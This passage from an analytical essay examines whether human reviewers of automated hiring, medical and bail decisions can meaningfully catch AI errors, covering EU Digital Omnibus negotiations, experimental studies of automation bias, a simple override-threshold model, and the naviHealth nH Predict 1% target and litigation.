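The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's text would abandon the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, seems to have had similar doubts. Its April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and changes only how the contract exception works. The preamble to its May compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), explains that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could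 also have made it.

The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. The logistics company would struggle to argue this today, because a recruiter could read all 300 of its applications. Under the May text, that objection would no longer be decisive. The company might then let the software reject applicants and involve a recruiter only when someone complained, although the AI Act's oversight duties would still limit this once they applied to the tool.

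The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a German news report, says that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Negotiations between Parliament and the governments can start only after that, so the wording could still change.

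### What career risk does to a review

These tests tend to require that the reviewer understand the output, have the relevant information, and have the power to change the result. The EU guidelines and California's definition include all three requirements. Neither sets a minimum review time, but the duty to consider other information implies that the reviewer must have enough time to do so.

The texts address independence less clearly. A reviewer is independent if neither the system nor a manager who prefers its results has decided the reviewer's conclusion in advance. The guidelines come closest to requiring this, because they demand that the reviewer have actual influence on the result. California requires that the reviewer have authority to change the decision "based on" their analysis, which arguably excludes a reviewer who reaches one conclusion but records another out of fear.

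Career risk affects some of these elements more than others. A recruiter worried about a bonus still understands a score of 62 as well as anyone else and can still open the CV, although asking the hiring manager about a gap in it reveals that they doubt the software. The effect on time is greater, because a recruiter who takes the ten minutes that the rules allow will look slow if appraisals reward the number of applications processed. The recruiter formally keeps the power to change the result. Career risk affects independence most, because it gives the recruiter a reason to agree with the software that has nothing to do with the applicant.

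A court that looks only at the button and the job description will miss this. A court that follows the SCHUFA approach is more likely to notice it, because that approach starts from what happens to people with low scores, but the court cannot use it to distinguish recruiters who agree with the software from recruiters who are afraid to disagree. The approach could also lead employers to require a minimum number of overrides. Recruiters would then have to change some results even when they saw no reason to, so their review would be no more independent than it is under a maximum.

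Proof that recruiters are punished for overriding the AI would help an applicant a great deal. For example, an email warning recruiters that overrides will count against them would be strong evidence that their review is a token gesture. But the recruiters are most likely to have that email, and they would be taking another risk by handing it over, while a successful claim under Article 22 would benefit only the applicant.

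## How well people catch and correct AI errors

Researchers have tested how well recruiters, bankers, doctors and members of the public can tell good recommendations from bad ones, mostly in simulations where disagreeing with the software carried no risk. In several of these, participants earned more money for better decisions. Fear for their careers can't explain the errors they let through, so the experiments give a rough idea of how many errors would remain if every reviewer had full protection.

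Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a reluctance to rely on software even when it does better than the person using it. It makes reviewers reject too many correct recommendations.

### Recruiters and bankers

The study closest to the EU's oversight rules comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and, in a second task, received a loan and chose how much to pay back. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose which one to hire for the adding task, or which one to lend to. Professionals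 earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The two models were fairly simple statistical models, not language models.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the advantage for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. The researchers had warned them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as their colleagues followed the fair one. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts that a notice is enough.

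The professionals often didn't follow the AI's recommendations, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants with AI earned no more than those without it, although most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. This last comparison probably makes the software look better than it is, because the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants the professionals later judged.

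People who often ignored the software still took on its bias. Recommendations can put a group at a disadvantage by tipping only some of the close choices in the same direction, even if no single choice looks wrong.

Software had a much stronger influence in a CV-screening experiment in the United States. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two White men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men had equally good CVs, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose a mostly White shortlist about 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who rated the recommendations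 as poor were still far less likely to choose mostly White shortlists when the AI favoured the other candidates.

These participants were not recruiters, and following the AI never led them to pass over a better candidate, because the four CVs were equally good. Each also saw only one list with the most extreme bias. A careful recruiter with a single shortlist might also have followed the AI. The recruiter at the logistics company noticed the problem with parental leave only after looking for similar cases, which few people would do with a deadline that evening.

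Both studies are simulations. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who studied hiring at a Danish recruitment platform, note that few researchers have compared the fairness of decisions by humans, AI and the two together.

### Doctors who consult language models

Medicine offers better evidence on catching errors, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered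 recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

These physicians still made mistakes when the AI was wrong, despite their training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Even so, the result should concern employers that rely on a course to satisfy Article 26(2) of the AI Act, since most recruiters are likely to get less than the 20 hours these physicians had.

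*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a reliability score with a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings behind the score. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light mostly helps by directing a busy doctor's attention to the recommendations that need a second look. It would fail if the rating models made the same mistake as the model they rate.

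Neither trial shows whether a physician who got a case wrong would have got it right without AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' unaided answers first in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They could revise each answer after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

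Physicians accepted the assistant's mistakes much more often when they thought its sources supported them. When their own answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, physicians gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a cited source supported the assistant, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support in the sources. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, the physicians who thought the sources supported a wrong answer had looked at the evidence and misjudged it, which is a different failure from clicking "accept" without reading.

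*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an experiment in pathology. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times, so AI advice changed about 7% of the assessments from right to wrong.

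Planting errors in half the cases exaggerates how often a doctor would encounter one with a good current model. Rarer errors mean less harm overall, but they also give reviewers less reason to stay alert. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study on "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse with a higher-quality AI.

### Whether fluent explanations increase deference

Language models can explain any output in confident prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who can't easily check the answer. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1, a language model, had correctly answered each of eight difficult maths and science problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 participants saw something different alongside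 the answers.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but its figures support a milder conclusion. All the explanations made people accept more right answers. Only the one-sided argument made them accept more wrong ones, by about four in a hundred, and with groups of 25 that difference could easily be chance. The result for arguments on both sides is the most useful for designers, because people who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the model's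 answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations can help a lot on some tasks and not at all on others. In one experiment, participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of them. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answers rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 27.5% of the time. A second group, which also saw the model's explanations, did so 47.5% of the time and accepted more of its right answers. This group got 72.5% of all questions right, more than the model alone, but still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

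The explanations brought no such gain on visual puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest share of any group with AI, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a puzzle raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same but made people more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes earlier research in which longer explanations also raised people's confidence in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

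The most likely reason for the difference is that people can check some explanations and not others. A reader can compare an argument about a logic question with the text of the question, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is hard to verify. Similarly, if a ranking tool attributes a low score to a two-year gap, the recruiter can look for the gap in the CV. If it describes the applicant as a weak match for the company's culture, the recruiter has a reason to agree but nothing to check. Explanations tend to increase deference, but if this account is right, that does harm mainly where the reviewer cannot test them.

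### When overrides make decisions worse

Reviewers may override AI recommendations too little, but there is also good evidence, some of it from real workplaces, that when people do override them, they often make things worse.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test marked each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer once the companies used the test. But managers who more often passed over better-rated applicants for worse-rated ones hired employees who left sooner. If these managers had known something useful that the test missed, their exceptions should have improved the results. Length of stay matters a good deal in jobs with high turnover, though managers care about other things too.

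Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied US judges who decide on bail with the help of a risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

Some overrides also harm particular groups. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of research and policy, cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about White defendants with the same risk score.

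*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Adding AI improved the result when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI alone was better.

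Trials with doctors fit this pattern. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which doctors improved with AI but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

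A fairly competent reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose the logistics company's software scores 300 applications and gets 40 of them wrong. The recruiter catches half of these errors but also wrongly reverses one in twenty of the good recommendations. That removes 20 errors and adds 13, so 33 remain. Now suppose the company buys better software that gets only 20 applications wrong. The same recruiter removes 10 errors and adds 14, leaving 24, which is worse than no review. This happens because better software leaves fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations to reverse by mistake.

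The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but some do more harm than others. Wrongly adding someone to a shortlist means the company holds an unnecessary interview, whereas wrongly leaving someone out can lose them a job. Average accuracy is also not the aim of Article 14, so a reviewer who stopped the software from penalising parental leave would serve the article's purpose even if the shortlist became slightly worse on average. However, reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's study did not reliably prevent discrimination either.

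This evidence suggests that if protecting the right to override only led to more overrides of every kind, decisions could well get worse. Much depends on whether the overrides people now avoid out of fear are better than the ones they already make. That is plausible, because someone who expects trouble for an override will presumably save it for a clear case, but none of these studies tested it.

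### What better reviewers have

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that the successful judges were more likely than the others to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking details of a case. Recruiters risk the same overreaction when they read an unusual CV, which contains plenty of striking details.

Private information of this kind probably also explains the best-known success of human oversight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the county's software showed wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had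 the caller's account and the family's records, and could notice when a score did not match them.

In the Joint Research Centre's study, by contrast, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information about each applicant, so an override could only reflect a different weighing of the same facts, or a prejudice. Unsurprisingly, overrides added little. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their own value in assessing an applicant's specific situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. The recruiter who knows what running a competitor's dispatch desk involves is in a better position, if they have time to read the CV closely.

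Feedback is harder to arrange. The professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. This problem is worse in hiring than in most fields, because a company sees how the people it hires perform but rarely learns what became of those it rejected. Practice does not automatically help either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they had used the algorithm repeatedly and been told how it worked.

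Time and effort also matter, though the evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. An employer who requires a written justification for overrides but not for approvals should therefore expect fewer overrides, even if no employee is afraid to override the AI.

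Experience helps people catch AI errors in some fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast-cancer assessments with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more advanced trainees resisted automation bias much better. There is no such evidence for hiring. Experience made no difference in the CV-screening experiment, and the experienced recruiters in the study that Kaya and Bogers cite did worse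 with better AI. Perhaps radiologists learn more from experience because they find out more often whether they were right.

Confidence in one's own judgment is an unreliable safeguard against AI errors. In the visual-puzzle experiment with 27 people, those who felt surer of their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. This protects people from the AI's errors only if their confidence is justified. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

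### The case that oversight gives false assurance

Green, who draws the most sweeping conclusion from the older research, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that most cannot. According to Green, this reliance is harmful because governments feel safe adopting flawed algorithms if a human will check them, and because it makes vendors and policymakers less accountable when the algorithms cause harm.

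In the United States, the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing, partly because judges keep discretion over how to use them. The evidence that judges use this discretion well is weak. Police officers in London, who also had no duty to follow the software, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

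Green's argument is strong against laws that count a human's presence as a safeguard without checking what the human achieves, but weaker as a claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. The Allegheny staff resisted wrong scores, a minority of judges beat the algorithm, and the dermatologists kept their correct answers in about two thirds of the cases where the assistant was wrong. Design also affects the results, as it did with the traffic lights. These findings suggest that whether oversight works depends on the reviewers, the task and the information they have, so somebody has to test it in each setting. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to require such tests.

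A test could also show an employer how much of the problem legal protection would solve. Suppose the logistics company gives its recruiters 20 applications with deliberately wrong scores in an anonymous exercise. If they miss 15, they lack attention, skill or information, and banning punishment for overrides won't help. They may need fewer applications per day, the full CV beside the score, or feedback on how earlier decisions turned out. But if they catch 15 in the exercise and correct only five of 20 similar errors in their daily work, they can evidently recognise a bad score, and something at work is keeping them from correcting it. The cause could be their workload, which the company can measure fairly easily, or what they expect to happen to them after an override. Legal protection can help only with the second.

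## How overriding a recommendation can damage a career

For a recruiter who uses a ranking tool, overriding a correct recommendation is usually riskier than following a wrong one. If a recruiter approves the tool's shortlist and the planner hired from it turns out badly, the recruiter can say they used the tool as the company intended. But if the recruiter adds a former dispatcher with a low score and that hire turns out badly, they can cite only their own judgment.

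This could explain why some recruiters spot bad scores in an anonymous exercise but leave similar ones uncorrected at work. Even recruiters who are neither timid nor indifferent to applicants may have worked out that accepting a bad score is less risky for them than wrongly overriding a good one.

### When an override is worth the risk

A small model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a recruiter thinks a recommendation has probability p of being wrong. They expect a penalty of A for a mistaken override and B for following a wrong recommendation. Overriding also takes effort c, such as reading the whole CV and writing a justification. A, B and c are measured in the same unit, such as points on an appraisal, and correct decisions earn no reward.

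Following the recommendation costs the recruiter pB on average, because they pay B only if it is wrong. Overriding costs (1 − p)A + c, because they pay A only if the recommendation was right, but make the effort in any case. Self-interest therefore favours overriding only if (1 − p)A + c is less than pB, which rearranges to:

p > (A + c) / (A + B)

Suppose a recruiter loses ten points for a mistaken override and two for following a wrong recommendation, and the effort of overriding counts as losing one point. Overriding is then the better choice for the recruiter only if they are more than 11/12, or about 92%, sure that the software is wrong. A recruiter who is 90% sure would still do better to approve its list. If the company cuts the penalty for a mistaken override to two points, the threshold falls to 75%. If overriding also takes no extra effort, it falls to 50%, and the recruiter can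 choose whichever option they think is more likely to be right.

| Situation | A | B | c | Override only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty for mistaken overrides | 10 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Equal penalties | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Equal penalties, no extra effort | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| No penalty for mistaken overrides | 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Heavy penalties for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
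| No penalty for following | 10 | 0 | 1 | never |

The numbers are invented, but some consequences of the formula don't depend on them. If a recruiter loses less by following a wrong recommendation than by making the effort to override it (B is smaller than c), the threshold is above 100%. A purely selfish recruiter would then approve a list they knew to be wrong, even if the company never punished anyone for an override. Protection from punishment works only if the reviewer also has a reason to get the decision right.

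An employer can also produce the 92% threshold without meaning to. A and B are averages, so they depend on how often the employer discovers each mistake. Suppose the logistics company deducts the same 20 points for either mistake. It discovers half of the mistaken overrides, because the people hired through them are in the office every day, but only one in ten of the good applicants it wrongly rejected. A is then 10 and B is 2.

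The threshold that suits the recruiter can be far from the one that suits the applicants. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a good applicant does four times as much harm as interviewing a weak one. Leaving effort aside, a recruiter who only wanted to limit this harm would override a low score whenever they thought it more than 20% likely to be wrong. If they thought that likelihood was between 20% and 92%, overriding would be good for the applicants and bad for the recruiter. Most recruiters presumably care about applicants to some extent and will override below 92%, even though doing so is bad for them.

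The threshold for overriding can also be too low. A recruiter who could get into trouble for following a wrong recommendation, but not for a mistaken override, would gain by overriding at the slightest doubt if the effort didn't matter to them. That would probably make decisions worse, since Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

So far the model has included a penalty only for mistakes. Some employers penalise any override, even a correct one, and this has the same effect in the model as extra effort. If A and B are both two points and c is one, a one-point penalty for every override raises the threshold from 75% to 100%, so the reviewer never gains by overriding.

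### The 1% target at naviHealth

Former staff of the American company naviHealth describe a penalty of this kind. naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients. *Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of reports for the health news outlet STAT, draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees to show how managers used these estimates.

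The reviewers were care coordinators, licensed health professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They ran the algorithm, collected the medical records and decided whether to support a longer stay. In 2022 naviHealth set them a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so if the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, the target was a combined stay of less than 101 days.

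That leaves little room for exceptions. One coordinator had 27 patients at the time of the reporting, and the algorithm projected 17 days for one of them. If it projected the same for all 27, the total would be 459 days and the allowance less than five. A nursing-home association told the US Senate about a patient for whom the algorithm projected 13.2 days, but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. A coordinator who supported the full treatment would have used more than three times that allowance, unless other patients left early.

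Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the additional days. Others described milder pressure before the 1% target, when managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date needed retraining. In 2021, several employees complained internally that the company had cut off payment for patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics.

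Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, lost her job in spring 2023. She said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve. Her account doesn't show how much the target contributed to the dismissal. This will often be unclear in such cases, because a reviewer who takes longer over difficult patients is also likely to fall behind on paperwork.

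UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth used the algorithm to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It said that physicians decide whether to deny coverage and apply Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson confirmed the 1% target but said it was one of several measures and that the company did not judge employees by it alone. If coordinators missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

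The evidence for the target is therefore strong, but what happened to people who missed it is less certain, because those accounts come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Several of them found the algorithm useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to its estimate becoming a date they had to meet.

An extra day in a nursing home showed up in a coordinator's monthly figures, but wrongful denials of care came to light much less often. Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, and only about 12% of these denials were appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The other denials may have been sounder, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but nobody checked.

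Ross and Herman report that when a patient appealed, managers asked what had gone wrong and what the coordinator could have done to get the patient out by the predicted date. An appeal could therefore count against the coordinator for missing that date, even though it was a sign that the recommendation was wrong.

### What the lawsuit may reveal

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. Their complaint also states that employees who departed from the algorithm faced discipline and dismissal. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* points out that the complaint cites STAT for this claim. The complaint therefore adds no independent evidence about the staff.

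In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. The remaining claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. No employee is a plaintiff, so Lynch would receive nothing even if the patients won completely.

The case still matters for reviewers because the parties disputed whether the patients could obtain documents on how naviHealth appraised, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth Group objected in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant. It argued that coordinators may approve care but not deny it, so their targets could not show whether physicians had relied on the algorithm. It also offered documents to show that physicians' pay did not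 depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

This argument leaves out how a case reaches a physician. If coordinators hesitate to approve longer stays, they send the physicians more cases, with weaker recommendations for further care. Even if the physicians were entirely independent, the target would still affect which patients' cases they saw. Ross and Herman also quote a supervisor who told coordinators that one physician was not necessarily reading everything they submitted.

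The magistrate judge sided with the patients on this point. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, describes the documents on coordinators as directly relevant. UnitedHealth must produce performance, pay and discipline records dating back to November 2017 for all coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on this kind of care. The judge refused to extend this to every naviHealth employee. The order decides only what the patients may see and does not rule on whether their allegations are true.

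These records could show whether coordinators who supported longer stays received worse appraisals, which former employees' recollections cannot establish. The public may not see them, however, and a trial is at least a year away. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the families sue on behalf of other patients. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for it, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September the court gave the families another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines for other steps,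 according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

### Recommendations as cover

naviHealth's target made it costly to depart from the algorithm. A recommendation can also influence reviewers by making it safer to agree. A judge who releases a defendant on bail risks public criticism if the defendant commits another crime. If an algorithm recommended the release, the judge can share the blame.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested for such an effect in Kentucky bail decisions. Judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others, for reasons that allowed a fair comparison. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

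The study separates recommendations from predictions. A prediction estimates how likely something is, such as a defendant failing to appear in court, while a recommendation is advice on what the judge should do about it. Albright found that adding a recommendation made a considerable difference even when judges already had the prediction. It should have made little difference if they used algorithms only as a source of information.

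Reduced liability is a plausible explanation, and Albright describes the results as consistent with it. But the study recorded what judges decided, not who was blamed. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they took it for official policy, or because it saved them from having to interpret a score. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright is more cautious and refers only to recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions.

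If liability is the reason, the wording on a reviewer's screen affects career risk. The logistics company's tool labels its scores "high fit" or "low fit", and a recruiter who rejects someone labelled "low fit" has a ready-made excuse. A score of 62 with no label would be a weaker excuse. Removing the labels would cost the company almost nothing, but recruiters might then invent their own cut-off, and a manager who wanted an excuse could still use the score.

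Following an AI recommendation can hardly protect someone from blame if nobody at their workplace pays attention to the tool. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in one US state, where judges routinely ignored a tool that predicts reoffending. Some called it useless, and others did not know that their courtrooms were supposed to use it. The interviews suggest that judges faced few consequences for ignoring it, since otherwise more of them would presumably have heard of it. Recruiters and care coordinators may find it harder to ignore their software, because few of them have a judge's independence.

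If most judges' overrides make decisions worse, a recommendation that discourages overrides could improve the average result. But following a recommendation protects people from blame whether the recommendation is good or bad. A recruiter who approves a shortlist because that is the safe choice for their career will do so whether or not the software has marked down women for taking parental leave.

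### When the reviewer takes the blame anyway

Following the software doesn't always protect the reviewer. Khan (2026) explains in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* that the researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way workers absorb responsibility when a system fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a worker can take the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it from criticism.

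Suppose one of the women with a parental leave gap sues the logistics company for discrimination. The company may reply that its recruiters make the final decision and can override any score. That would be formally true, and it would shift attention from the software to the recruiter who had to review 300 applications in a day.

UnitedHealth's defence in the Minnesota case is somewhat similar. The company maintains that only physicians deny care, that they review each patient individually, and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. It does not accuse any physician of a mistake, but if a court found a denial unjustified, the error would, on this account, be a physician's rather than the algorithm's.

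The moral crumple zone is compatible with the idea that following is safer, because the two tend to apply at different times. In everyday work, a manager has little reason to criticise someone for agreeing with software that the company chose. After a lawsuit or a scandal, the company may want to show that a person was at fault. Suppose that only one wrong approval in 200 has such consequences, but that the recruiter then loses 400 points. Averaged over all wrong approvals, B is still only two. A recruiter who has never seen a scandal may behave as if B were zero, and then be badly hurt when one happens.

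An employer could try to increase overrides by punishing recruiters more often for following bad recommendations. Raising B from two to ten, with A still at ten, lowers the threshold from 92% to 55%, but it also makes the job riskier. If a recruiter thinks a recommendation is 40% likely to be wrong, the expected penalty for approving it rises from 0.8 points to four. Overriding it would still carry seven, including the effort, so the recruiter no longer has a low-risk option. Removing the penalty for mistaken overrides and leaving B at two would lower the threshold slightly further, to 50%, without adding to anyone's risk.

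Shielding workers from blame for an AI's mistakes can unintentionally discourage them from overriding it. Khan describes a Californian bill, AB 2575, that would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This seems fair to a nurse who followed a faulty system in good faith, but if the bill protected only those who followed the system, overriding it would become relatively riskier. Even if it protected both decisions, a selfish reviewer would have only the effort of overriding to consider, and would approve everything. How serious this is depends on the bill's final wording and on how much of a nurse's career risk comes from lawsuits rather than from their employer.

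The European Parliament resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites an OECD survey in which 28% of managers worried that it was unclear who would be accountable if a decision made with algorithmic management tools turned out to be wrong. In the same survey, 27% were concerned that they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations. However, 60% believed that the tools improved their own decisions.

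The 28% does not measure fear of dismissal, since a manager might instead worry that nobody will answer for a mistake or that somebody else will escape responsibility. But managers who don't know who would be blamed have a reason to choose whatever looks most normal, which is probably following the software if the company has just paid for it. Managers who don't understand how the tool reached its result are in an even weaker position to override it, because they would still have to explain why it was wrong.

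### Penalties that leave little trace

Most adverse treatment for overriding a recommendation is probably less dramatic than dismissal. An output target can penalise people for overriding even if it never mentions overrides. A recruiter who has to review 300 applications in a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on one doubtful score uses up the time for almost seven applications. If the recruiter does this for 20 applicants, they have to review the other 280 in about 54 seconds each or miss the target.

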